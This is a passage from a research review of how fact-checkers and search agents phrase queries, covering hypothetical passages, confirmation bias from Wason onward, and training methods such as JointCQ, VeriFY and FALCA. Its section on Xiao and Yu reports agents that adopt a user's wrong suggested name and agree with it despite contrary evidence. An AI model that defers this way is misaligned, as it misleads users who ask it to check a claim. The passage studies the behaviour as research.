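An imagined passage might help because it sounds like a fact-check, or because the model remembers the facts and writes them into the passage. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on HerO, tried to separate these explanations using seven models and three datasets: AVeriTeC, FEVER (claims based on Wikipedia) and SciFact (claims based on scientific abstracts). For each claim, they checked whether the reference evidence implied at least one sentence of the model's passage. If it did, they took this as a sign that the model already knew some of the evidence.

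With GPT-4o mini, this was true of 84% of FEVER claims, 59% of SciFact claims and 68% of AVeriTeC claims. The table shows its results with five retrieved pieces of evidence. Recall is the share of the reference evidence that the search found, and F1 measures the accuracy of the verdicts, giving each label equal weight.

| Search text | FEVER, recall | SciFact, recall | AVeriTeC, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
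| Claim alone, all claims | 26.8 | 55.1 | 33.9 |
| With imagined passage, all claims | 37.3 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Passage contained known evidence | 40.0 | 68.4 | 37.0 |
| Passage did not | 23.4 | 50.8 | 30.3 |

When the passage contained no known evidence, the results were worse than the average for searching with the claim alone. Yoon and colleagues conclude that imagined passages may help little with obscure or new facts, where fact-checkers most need help.

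But the first row averages all claims, while the last covers only those where the model showed no knowledge of the evidence, and these may be harder to check by any method. For FEVER, suppose searching with the claim alone finds 23.4% of the evidence for these claims and 27.5% for the others. Those figures give the overall average of 26.8%, and the passages then do no harm. If the two figures were instead 16.8% and 28.7%, the passages would help both groups in the same proportion. Running the claim-only search separately on each group would show how the passages affect each one.

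The pattern on FEVER is also less uniform than it appears in the table. For four of the seven models, passages without known evidence still gave better recall than the overall average for the claim alone.

One of the paper's examples shows how the method can go wrong. A 2020 claim said that US deaths that year were not materially different from those in the previous five years, but the reference evidence showed far more. The model wrote a passage, headed like a news story, saying that mortality had remained steady and crediting advances in medicine. A search based on that passage looks for articles that agree with the false claim. This risk is greater when a model checks its own draft, since the draft is most likely to be wrong where the model lacks the facts.

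### People who search with a false article's words

People also take their search terms from the claim they are checking. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Aslett and colleagues reported that searching online to evaluate false news articles could make people more likely to believe them. They suspected that people searched for distinctive terms from the article that reliable outlets rarely use, so the results were mostly unreliable pages that agreed with it.

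In *Query Smarter, Trust Better* (2025), Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues reanalyzed the 765 queries that Aslett's participants typed while checking misleading articles. About 46% of the queries came from people who ended up believing the article. Their queries shared more words with the headline, and the overlap stayed high from one query to the next. Among people who recognized the article as misleading, the overlap started lower and fell.

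The people who were not fooled also searched slightly more (1.8 queries on average, compared with 1.5). Their results came from sources with an average NewsGuard credibility rating of 87 out of 100, compared with 83 for the people who believed the article. These are correlations, though. Someone who already doubts a story may avoid its wording and keep searching, and would probably have rejected it anyway.

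To vary the queries directly, Elsweiler and colleagues had Llama 3 write them for 17 of the false articles and sent them to Bing. The model saw either the headline, the headline and first paragraph, or the full text, and wrote up to four further queries after reading the search results. For the first query, the average NewsGuard scores were 94.6, 95.3 and 94.1, respectively. Only the 1.2-point difference between the last two was statistically significant. By the fifth query, the differences had almost disappeared.

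The model copied little from the headline even when it saw nothing else, and somewhat more when it had the full text. But the simulation was a poor test of Aslett's explanation because the articles were more than two years old, and the high scores suggest that many unreliable pages had disappeared from the results by then.

The third study used four misleading articles that were only a few days old. Elsweiler and colleagues randomly assigned 200 Americans to see one of four search tips or none. Each person then searched the web to judge one article.

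| Tip | Average NewsGuard score of results | Recognized the article as misleading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 60.0% |
| Read the first paragraph before searching | 90.3 | 57.1% |
| Use your own words | 90.8 | 55.1% |
| Make several queries | 91.3 | 51.3% |
| Read all the search results before writing a query | 91.9 | 77.8% |

The tips made no significant difference to the quality of the results, the outcome the researchers had committed in advance to testing. The advice to read all the results looks promising, but it was the best of four attempts. With about 40 people per group, its lead over no tip is only around seven people. The tip that directly discouraged copying did not help people recognize false articles.

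As in the other study of real searchers, queries that shared more words with the headline tended to return lower-rated sources, with a correlation of −0.26. But there is no good evidence yet that telling people to change their wording protects them. Many may have ignored the tip, and Elsweiler and colleagues suggest that some were overconfident about spotting false news.

NewsGuard also rates whole sites, so a high score doesn't mean that a page contradicts the article, or even discusses it. Every article in the three studies was misleading, so the studies didn't measure how often the same kind of query confirms a true article. The likelihood ratio of a confirming search result depends on that rate too. Copying the headline of a true story may be a quick way to find other reliable reports of it.

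## Search agents that start from a wrong hypothesis

A search agent is a language model that writes a query, reads the results and chooses the next query. If it starts from a wrong answer, it may build every later query around that answer. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people since 1960.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and learned each time whether the set followed the rule. Wason told them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident.

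In Wason's experiment, students tried sets of three numbers to work out a rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right the first time, and 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers increase by 2. Wason compared each set with the reasons the student had given so far. For every set that fit those reasons, the successful six tried an average of 1.79 that conflicted with them, while the other 22 averaged 0.24. Fifteen of the 22 tried no conflicting sets. The 22 also announced a rule sooner, after an average of 3.7 sets, compared with 8.0 for the six.

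In 16 of 31 cases, after a student learned that a rule was wrong, their next set still fit that rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, much as SAFE reworded a query that had already failed.

### When a fitting test can refute a hypothesis

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, replied that choosing cases that fit a hypothesis, which they call a positive test, is not always a mistake. Whether a positive test can refute the hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. The table uses their examples for a student who thinks the rule is "increasing by 2".

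| True rule | Sets that fit the hypothesis | Sets that don't fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | Always get "yes", so they can't refute it | 2, 4, 7 gets "yes" and refutes it |
| Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets "no" and refutes it | 4, 6, 2 gets "yes" and refutes it |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets "no" and refutes it | Always get "no", so they can't refute it |

Wason deliberately chose a rule of the first kind. With a rule of the third kind, a student who tried only conflicting sets would never discover the mistake.

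People usually don't know which row they are in, but they may know how common the property is. Let t be the share of all cases that have the property, and suppose the hypothesis picks out about the same share. Klayman and Ha show that

chance that a positive test refutes ÷ chance that a negative test refutes = (1 − t) / t

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 people have an illness, and a hypothesis picks out 100 people, of whom 60 are ill. Examining one of those 100, a positive test, has a 40% chance of refuting the hypothesis, while examining one of the other 900, of whom 40 are ill, has only a 4.4% chance. The positive test is nine times as likely to expose the error, which matches the ratio 0.9 / 0.1.

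Advice to "look for evidence against" a hypothesis can mean testing cases where the hypothesis predicts a "no", or running whichever test is most likely to prove it wrong. The second is close to Mayo's idea of a severe test. Klayman and Ha point out that philosophers of science recommend the second, while experiments on people have mostly measured the first.

A positive test can work well for a claim about a single fact. If Ilse Brandt did not win the Lindqvist Medal in 1987, looking her up in a complete list of winners will show that. A web search for "Ilse Brandt Lindqvist Medal 1987" is less reliable, because a search engine returns pages that match the words, whereas Wason gave a correct "yes" or "no" every time.

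### Language models on the number task

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a harder version of the 2-4-6 task. Each game starts with three numbers that fit four rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, the numbers −9, 55, −71 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, mix positive and negative numbers, and include a multiple of 3. The model guesses the rule, proposes another three numbers, learns whether they follow the hidden rule, and guesses again, for 45 rounds.

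The researchers tested eight models, three of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 11 settings with 80 games each. The models found the rule in anywhere from 6% of games (Qwen3-8B without reasoning) to 73% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). In every setting, they proposed more sets that fit their current guess than sets that conflicted with it, with between 0.14 and 0.72 conflicting sets for each fitting one.

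Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two remedies from research on people:

- **Think-in-Opposites** tells the model to pick one property of its previous set and create a new set with the opposite property.
- **Dual-Goal** asks for two rules, one for sets labeled DAX and one for sets labeled MED. DAX sets follow the hidden rule and MED sets break it.

The Dual-Goal labels give the model a second hypothesis to test. Klayman and Ha describe an earlier experiment in which people who saw these labels used even fewer negative tests than usual but solved the task much more often, because they ran positive tests of both rules.

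The table gives average success rates, calculated from the published results.

| | No remedy | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six settings with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five settings without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline result, an average rise from 42% to 56%, matches only the settings with reasoning. Without reasoning, Dual-Goal lowered the average.

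Settings with a higher ratio of conflicting sets generally succeeded more often, but the ratio can't fully explain the success. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and the two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. With Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B improved from 50% to 59% although its ratio barely changed. A model can apparently succeed by choosing more informative sets without choosing more conflicting ones. Jhaveri and colleagues accept Klayman and Ha's point that a set that fits a guess can refute it if the guess is too broad, but they kept Wason's measure because their hidden rules were generally broad.

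The benefit carried over to some other tasks. Qwen3-8B became better at correcting its wrong answers in mathematics after training on number sets it had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt. Given up to five more attempts after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, up from 33% before training. Qwen3-32B improved only from 73% to 80%, which could be due to chance.

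### A user who suggests the wrong name

In the number task, the feedback is always correct, but the search agents that Xiao and Yu (2026) studied in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* have to find and judge conflicting documents. Xiao and Yu invented small worlds with fictional people, so that models couldn't answer from memory and the researchers knew which document supported which answer.

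In one question, the agent must identify who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. The correct answer is Dagny Vantiel, whom three firsthand records from the time name as the author. Three later records name Maren Corvane instead, and the remaining documents are irrelevant. Each world contains 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long. A keyword search tool returns up to three documents per query, each with a title and a few words of text, and a second tool opens a document in full. The agent can use the tools eight times in total before it must answer.

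In one version, the agent gets only the question. In another, the user adds "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane", expresses doubt and asks the agent to check. Xiao and Yu ran both versions in 200 worlds per model and recorded whether the agent:

1. retrieved at least one document that supported the correct name, which they call counter-evidence because it contradicts the user's suggestion
2. opened at least one such document
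3. gave the right answer

An agent can therefore fail because its searches never return the counter-evidence, because it doesn't open the search results that contain it, or because it reads the counter-evidence and still gives the wrong name. In the table, the figure before each arrow was measured without the suggestion, and the figure after it was measured with the wrong suggestion.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Retrieved counter-evidence | Opened it | Gave the wrong name after opening it | Main failure |
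|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% | Not retrieved |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% | Not retrieved |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% | Not opened |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% | Not heeded |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% | Not heeded |
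| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% | Not heeded |
| Opus 5 | None detected | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% | – |
| Sonnet 5 | None detected | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% → 1% | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% → 0% | – |

Xiao and Yu left out a tenth model, Fable 5, because it returned too many empty responses. Even without a suggestion, the agents retrieved no counter-evidence in about a quarter of the worlds.

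For most models, accuracy roughly equals the share of runs in which the agent opened counter-evidence multiplied by the share of those runs in which it then avoided the wrong name. For Sol, this product is 75% without the suggestion (0.755 × 0.99) and 33% with it, which matches the published loss of 42 points. Sol never gave the wrong name after opening counter-evidence, so its problem was almost entirely in how it searched.

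The result was different for MiniMax, where the same calculation gives 57% without the suggestion and 37% with it. If MiniMax had opened less counter-evidence but judged what it opened as well as before, its accuracy would have been 52%. About 5 points of the 20-point drop therefore come from reading less, and about 15 from giving the wrong name after reading the right document.

The last stage partly tests how well a model judges sources, since the correct answer depends on trusting firsthand records over later ones. MiniMax often failed at this even when given no suggestion. Because the documents are short, the few words shown in the search results can already reveal a name, so "opened" doesn't capture everything an agent saw.

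Correct suggestions generally raised accuracy, by 2.0 to 30.5 points, with the largest gain for Luna. By the calculation above, Luna was right about 61% of the time without a suggestion and about 92% of the time with a correct one. With a wrong suggestion, it was right about 18% of the time and agreed with the user the other 82%. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is about 0.92 / 0.82, or 1.1, so a user who asks Luna to check a name in this setting learns almost nothing when it agrees. For Opus 5, the ratio is at least 3.4.

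### Biased searching or repeated words?

Luna and Sol missed the counter-evidence because many of their queries included the wrong name. Luna included it in 14% of its queries without the suggestion and in 79% with it. For Sol, the share rose from 15% to 68%. The share of Luna's queries that returned more documents for the wrong name than for the right one rose from 40% to 84%.

The search tool ranks documents by the words they share with the query, so a query that includes "Maren Corvane" will return documents about her whatever its purpose. Luna may have been searching for support for the user's idea, which would be confirmation bias, or it may simply have put every detail from the request into the query. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Running the same queries without the candidate's name would show how much of the loss came from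 the name alone.

In both cases, the query should leave out the suggested name, as an open question does. But this won't help every model. After the suggestion, MiniMax used the wrong name in only 8% of its queries, fewer than before, and still lost 21.5 points.

The suggestion also came from a user, so deference to the user could explain part of the effect, as it could with questions that presuppose a false claim. A model that checks its own draft starts from its own answer instead. Xiao and Yu included a version in which the agent had to state its own hypothesis before searching. The change in accuracy ranged from a 6.0-point loss to a 9.5-point gain, and only the 9.5-point gain, for GLM-5, was clearly more than chance. That is mildly reassuring, but the test used a fictional book, and a model can't have a settled false belief about one.

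### Instructions to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu tested two instructions, adding one at a time to the agent's standing prompt in runs where the user suggested a wrong name. The first was to search explicitly for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering. The second was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. The table shows the change in percentage points from runs with the same wrong suggestion but no added instruction.

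| Model | Accuracy, search for evidence against | Counter-evidence opened, same instruction | Accuracy, read both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +39.5 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +1.5 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +34.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +22.5 | +1.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 | −12.5 |

Telling agents to search for evidence against the hypothesis recovered nearly all of Sol's loss and about two thirds of Luna's and Qwen3-Next's. Telling them to read both sides helped less, perhaps because an agent that has seen only one name can follow that instruction without searching again.

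GLM-5 was already opening the counter-evidence, so its gain must come from how it used what it read. The gain was larger than the loss the wrong suggestion had caused, so the instruction might also have helped with no suggestion at all.

MiniMax opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate, possibly because every world contains documents against both names. If MiniMax first settled on the right name, an instruction to find evidence against it would lead MiniMax to the three later records that name someone else. The published results don't show whether this happened.

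The instructions' effect on true claims would also matter. Xiao and Yu tested the instructions only with wrong suggestions, so they measured how many errors the instructions corrected but not how many right answers the instructions might change to wrong ones.

### First results and earlier dead ends

An agent can also pick up a wrong hypothesis from its first page of results. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents only three tool calls and fixed the first page to contain one document for the wrong name, one for the right name and one irrelevant document. They varied only the order of the first two.

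Putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers in all nine models with usable results. The increase ranged from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66.0 for MiniMax. GLM-5's rate had little room to rise because the model declined to choose a name in 89% of runs. The rate also rose in the three models that had resisted the user's suggestion, by 26.0 points for Opus 5, 16.5 for Sonnet 4.6 and 15.0 for Sonnet 5.

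Opus 5's errors came from stopping too early. When the wrong document came first, it opened a document for the right name in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong name in those 58 runs, but it did in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax opened the right document in 181 runs and still gave the wrong name in 66% of them.

When the prompt contained all the evidence and the agents did not need to search, only Qwen3-Next showed a clear effect of order (7.5 points). The agents also saw full documents instead of short extracts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching. But it suggests that a checker should collect and read several documents before it starts to form an answer.

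Earlier searches can also keep an agent on the wrong track. Xiao and Yu inserted a record of ten fruitless searches into the agent's history and measured how often it then found a productive line of search. Qwen3-Next did so in every run with no history, in 87% of runs after an equally long record of irrelevant searches, and in 23.5% after the fruitless ones. For seven other models, the fruitless record lowered the rate by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points compared with the irrelevant one. Whether the prompt described the earlier work as the agent's own or someone else's made no clear difference. Starting again with only the question in the prompt, as factored answering does, would remove such a record.

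### Does the choice of documents matter on real material?

In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited agents that search real documents. They mainly asked whether the documents an agent reads point in the same direction as the full set it could have read.

In one experiment, each document received a score from −1, for evidence against a claim, to +1, for evidence in favor. The same agent then ran twice on the same documents, once with supporting evidence ranked first and once with opposing evidence ranked first. If search choices didn't matter, the average score of the documents read would be about the same in both runs.

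One test ran Open Deep Research, a publicly available research agent, on 36 debatable claims from the PERSPECTRUM dataset. The ranking changed the average stance of the first two documents read by 0.58, a little more than half the 1.0 change that would come from replacing one purely supporting document with a purely opposing one. In 49% of runs, the documents read pointed in a different direction (for, against or neutral) from the full collection.

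The difference also affected later searches. Both runs in each pair began with the same query, but by the fourth search, 64% of pairs had different queries and 75% had read a different sequence of documents.

The effect was smaller on medical questions from systematic reviews. The averages differed by 0.24 over four rounds of searching, and by only about 0.04 in a separate analysis of other medical questions. Medical studies often report results that are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative, so swapping one study for another may change the average less.

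Xiao and colleagues also compared the agent's choice of documents with random choice in 4,800 runs on medical questions. The effect of the agent's choices was fairly repeatable across runs on the same question, with a reliability of about 0.68, where 1 is perfect. The effect of letting the agent decide when to stop was hardly repeatable, with a reliability of about 0.10.

These results show that search choices change the evidence an agent reads, but not that they change its written conclusion, because the "conclusion" in the study is the average score of the documents. An agent that read three weak studies in favor and one strong study against might still reach the right verdict. The two rankings were also deliberately one-sided, and no agent was given a wrong hypothesis to start from.

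The paper offers a way to correct for one-sided reading afterward. A model first predicts the score of every document in the collection. The method then adjusts the average prediction using the errors on the documents the agent read, giving less weight to documents the agent was more likely to pick. In a collection of ten, for example, a document with a 40% chance of selection gets a quarter of the weight it would have had if the agent had chosen at random.

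This cut the average error on the debatable claims from 0.57 to 0.23. But the predictions alone had an error of 0.24, so the adjustment added little. The method also requires a fixed collection and a record of every selection probability, which an agent searching the open web doesn't have.

### Wrong turns on the open web

Estimates of how often agents get stuck on a wrong hypothesis depend heavily on the definition. In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) analyzed four agent systems on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. They counted a run as showing confirmation bias when misleading early results led the agent to use at least half its queries on wrong candidates. By that definition, 6.7% to 9.7% of runs showed it, while 34% to 59% had searches too vague to narrow down the answer.

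In one example, the answer was a Kenyan actor, but the first query included "filipina actress", and the 48th was still about the Philippines. Failing to use the evidence was often a larger problem. In 31% of runs, the team's own system had the right answer in its material but didn't use it.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, traced about 78% of failed BrowseComp runs to the early choice of a search direction. This doesn't contradict the lower figure, because it is a share of failed runs rather than all runs and it includes vague searches as well as fixation on one candidate.

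Zhou and colleagues measured how often agents searched for a specific candidate and how often they switched direction. Agents that named candidates but rarely switched succeeded 25% of the time, and those that switched often but searched vaguely succeeded 26% of the time. Agents that named candidates and switched often had the highest success rate, so having a hypothesis was not the problem in itself. These are correlations, and harder questions may also produce vaguer searches.

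The HypoSearch system makes the agent consider rival hypotheses from the start. A model proposes up to five hypotheses, and a separate search explores each one independently of the others. Each search reports the evidence for and against its hypothesis and what remains uncertain. Another model compares the reports and either answers or proposes new hypotheses. The table shows accuracy on a small subset of BrowseComp.

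| Model | One search | Majority vote of five | Most confident of five | HypoSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K25 | 58.3% | 65.0% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 46.7% | 56.7% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.3% | 61.7% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

Running five independent searches gives most of the same improvement over one search. All the scores are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests a test of 60 questions. If so, HypoSearch beat the better of the two alternatives by one question with each model. It also came first on the three other benchmarks, usually by one or two points, so the advantage may be real but small. The reduction in tool calls is clearer. With Kimi-K25, HypoSearch used about 133 per question, compared with about 205 for five independent searches.

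## Training and instructing models to ask better questions

A one-line instruction telling a search agent to look for counter-evidence helps some models greatly but makes others less accurate. Of four recent projects that go further, three train models using selected examples or rewards, and the fourth gives agents detailed written guidance. All four report better results, but it is often unclear how much of the improvement comes from better questions.

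### JointCQ: queries that meet a checklist

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JointCQ*, trained one model to read a question and its answer and, in a single pass, list the claims and write a Google query for each. They selected training examples with a checklist that requires the source text to support each claim, the claims together to cover everything checkable, and each claim to make sense alone. The table shows the criteria for queries, with most examples shortened or reworded.

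| Criterion | Claim | Rejected query | Accepted query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Mozart's father was Johann Strauss II | A question about the father of Strauss | Who is Mozart's father? |
| Conciseness | Grapes and vines stand for Christ's link with the Eucharist, for spiritual growth and for abundance | A question about Christian symbolism that repeats all of these details | What is the symbolism of vines and grapes in Christianity? |
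| Usability | Comte considered reason a tool and not a source of knowledge | A string of keywords | What was Comte's view on the role of reason in acquiring knowledge? |

The accepted queries all leave the disputed detail blank, but the checklist doesn't require this. For example, "Was Johann Strauss II Mozart's father?" is also relevant, concise and natural. The criteria don't cover whether a false claim would get a different result from a true one.

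Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on examples selected using another model's judgments. Four open models first answered 4,000 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Qwen3-32B then wrote the claims and queries and judged them against the checklist. Only 61.8% of claims made sense alone, but 98.2% of queries passed for conciseness and 99.4% for usability, so the filter removed few queries on those grounds. It never ran a search to see what a query would find. The training used 1,800 of the selected examples.

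JointCQ correctly judged 74.2% of answers in ANAH, a set of answers with labeled errors, compared with 71.4% for FacTool using GPT-4.1. On the Chinese set HalluQA, JointCQ scored 80.6% and FacTool 56.8%. JointCQ also made one search per judgment, while FacTool made two.

Xu and colleagues compared searching with a query to searching with the claim itself, a comparison missing from FacTool's results. They kept the claims, search engine and judge the same. Searching with the claim lowered the F1 score for detecting false sentences by 4.8 points, or by 4.0 when they counted only the sentences that the system could check. The table gives results for those sentences.

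| Version | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.9% | 74.2 |
| Claims used as queries | 76.6% | 70.2 |
| Training examples not filtered | 77.4% | 72.3 |
| Only the queries filtered | 78.3% | 72.9 |
| Untrained Qwen3-32B writes claims, then queries | 76.0% | 71.0 |

This is fairly good evidence that a separate query works better than the claim's own words, although the accuracy gain is only about 38 sentences in 1,640. It is weaker evidence that training improved the queries, because the untrained version in the last row also wrote different claims, and filtering the queries alone raised F1 by only 0.6 points.

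The judge's instructions may also have affected the result. They define a hallucination as a claim that relevant search results don't support, so a page that covers the subject but omits the detail counts against a true claim. Neutral queries probably find more such pages than queries that reuse the claim's wording. But accuracy rose along with F1, so the neutral queries did more than make the judge reject more claims.

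### VeriFY: a model that questions its own answers

*Do I Really Know?* describes VeriFY, which trains a model to run a check similar to Chain-of-Verification whenever it answers a question. Each training example comes from the following steps:

1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, writes a verification question.
3. The original model answers that question without seeing its first answer.
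4. It answers the trivia question again, with the verification question and answer in the prompt.
5. A judge compares the two answers to the trivia question. If they agree, the example ends with the first answer. If they conflict, it ends with a statement that the model doesn't know.

The larger model can use nine strategies for the verification question. The paper illustrates them with the wrong answer "Toronto" to a question about Canada's capital.

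| Strategy | Verification question | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | What Canadian city serves as the official seat of the national government? | Nothing about Toronto |
| Abstraction | What role does Toronto play in Canada's political system? | Nothing in dispute |
| Implication | If Toronto were the capital, where would Parliament be? | Nothing, but it asks the model to suppose the error |
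| Disjunction | If Toronto were the capital, which city would host Parliament? | The same |
| Comparison | If Toronto were the capital because of its size, would New York be the US capital? | The same |
| Inverse | Toronto is the capital of which country? | That Toronto is a national capital |
| Timeline | When and why was Toronto chosen as the capital of Canada? | That Toronto is the capital |
| Justification | What makes Toronto the capital? | That Toronto is the capital |
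| Authority | Where could one find an official source confirming it? | That such a source exists |

When the researchers trained models on one strategy at a time, the choice of strategy made little difference, even though four of the nine take the error for granted, which should make them poor tests. The researchers measured performance with an F1 score that combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of its original right answers that it still gives. Rephrasing scored highest, with 81.2 for Gemma-2-2B and 91.2 for Gemma-2-9B. The lowest scores were 78.3 for the smaller model, with justification questions, and 89.9 for the larger one, with inverse questions. Mixing the four best strategies worked better than using one, but adding more lowered the score slightly.

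Bad questions may have done so little harm because the model trained only on checks that had worked. The researchers kept an example only if the check upheld a right first answer or rejected a wrong one. If "When and why was Toronto chosen?" led the model to repeat the wrong answer "Toronto", they discarded the example. Counting the examples discarded for each strategy would measure the quality of its questions more directly.

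This selection also removes every settled false belief, so the finished model has no examples of how to handle them.

The question writer's prompt also included the correct answer, whereas the trained model has to write its own questions without knowing it. The instructions forbid hints and new facts, but the sample question for Canada adds that the city houses the Parliament buildings, which could help the model recall Ottawa. After training, the model's first answer also stays in its context while it answers its questions, as in the joint variant of Chain-of-Verification.

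### Why VeriFY skips the wrong answers in training

Training on a text makes a model more likely to write that text. An example that begins with "Toronto" and later rejects it would therefore also teach the model to answer "Toronto". VeriFY prevents this by leaving wrong answers out of the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. If Hⱼ is 1 for a stage that contains a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, then

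loss = −Σ log p(word | everything before it)

where the sum covers only the words in stages with Hⱼ = 0. The wrong answer stays in the text, so the model still learns how to respond to it. A stricter version, span masking, leaves out everything up to the last wrong answer. If the second answer is also wrong, the verification question goes too.

The table shows results with span masking on TriviaQA. The last column divides the share of correct answers that remained by the share of false answers that remained, which gives a rough likelihood ratio for the check.

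| Model | Correct answers | False answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.5% → 55.5% | 40.8% → 19.6% | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0% → 74.7% | 22.0% → 10.0% | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% → 61.1% | 32.2% → 10.5% | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% → 75.8% | 14.8% → 9.7% | 1.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8% → 70.9% | 23.1% → 7.2% | 3.0 |

Across all eight models tested, false answers fell by 34% to 76%, while correct answers fell by 1.1 to 6.0 percentage points. The paper's summary reports a smaller reduction in false answers, 9.7% to 53.3%, perhaps because it covers other datasets too. Training without masking usually gave a somewhat worse balance between reducing false answers and keeping correct ones.

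VeriFY reduces errors by withholding answers, even when the check has found the right one. In one training example, a model names Eisenhower as the president in office when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared. The verification question leads to the correct answer, Truman, but the example still ends with an "I don't know" response.

The verification questions probably explain only part of VeriFY's performance. Asking Gemma-2-9B the original question several times and withholding inconsistent answers left 74.0% correct and 11.3% false, almost the same as VeriFY. On some smaller models, that simpler method discarded far more correct answers.

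Another experiment suggests that the benefit depends less on question quality than on whether the training examples match what the model can and can't answer correctly. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on examples built from its own answers, 85.3% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 67.6% before training. With examples built from Gemma-2-9B's answers, the figure was 69.2%, and the model withheld only 0.3% of its answers. Gemma-3-27B wrote the verification questions in both cases.

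The researchers also tried inserting unrelated questions and answers into prompts without further training, which worked less well than VeriFY. A fairer test would put unrelated questions into the training examples.

### FALCA: credit for refuting a candidate

Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FALCA*, trained search agents to propose answers and then try to refute them. One agent, the Searcher, looks for candidate answers. At intervals, it condenses its work into a short record, and a separate agent, the Falsifier, tests each candidate. The Falsifier searches first for contradictions and then for support, and returns "reject", "survive" or "uncertain", with suggestions for further searches.

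A good query in this system tests a condition that the right answer must meet. In one task, the Searcher proposed the Indian sportsman Joseph G Abraham, who matched the clues about an award and a gold medal. The Falsifier found that he failed two of the question's conditions because he was born after India's independence and had won his medal in Guangzhou, which is not a capital city. It recommended searching for Indian gold medalists born before independence, and the Searcher found the right answer, Tulsidas Balaram.

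The Falsifier is also instructed not to return "survive" merely because its search found no contradiction, since a candidate needs direct support for the main conditions. But it receives the Searcher's record and the evidence for the candidate, so it is less independent than an answerer in factored answering.

Training starts with examples of successful searches for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model tries many searches and training strengthens the steps that earn credit. Rewarding only the final answer gave a weak signal, because in about 66% of the groups of attempts at the same question, every attempt got the same reward. Dou and colleagues therefore combine three rewards:

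- **Run:** 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- **Segment:** a share of the credit for each intermediate fact the question requires. The segments are the stretches of work between condensed records, and the credit for a fact goes to those leading up to it.
- **Step:** a score from a judge model of −1 (harmful), 0 (neutral), 1 (useful) or 2 (critical), rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The judge considers, among other things, whether the step refuted an unsupported candidate or resolved a conflict.

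For a run with K segments, the credit for a step is

credit = λ₁ × run / √K + λ₂ × segment + λ₃ × step

where the three weights add up to 1.

Suppose the weights are equal and a question needs two facts worth 0.5 each. The model finds these facts in segments 1 and 3 of a four-segment run. Segment 1 gets 0.5, segments 2 and 3 get 0.25 each, and segment 4 gets nothing. A critical step in segment 2, such as refuting a wrong candidate, receives 0.58 if the final answer is right and 0.42 if it is wrong. A neutral step in the same segment receives 0.36 when the answer is right, so a good refutation in a failed run can receive more than a neutral step in a successful one.

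The table shows average scores over five benchmarks. All versions use Qwen3.5-4B.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary search system | 51.8 |
| Untrained, with Falsifier | 55.5 |
| Full system without Falsifier | 52.8 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with the run reward only | 60.1 |
| Full system | 64.7 |

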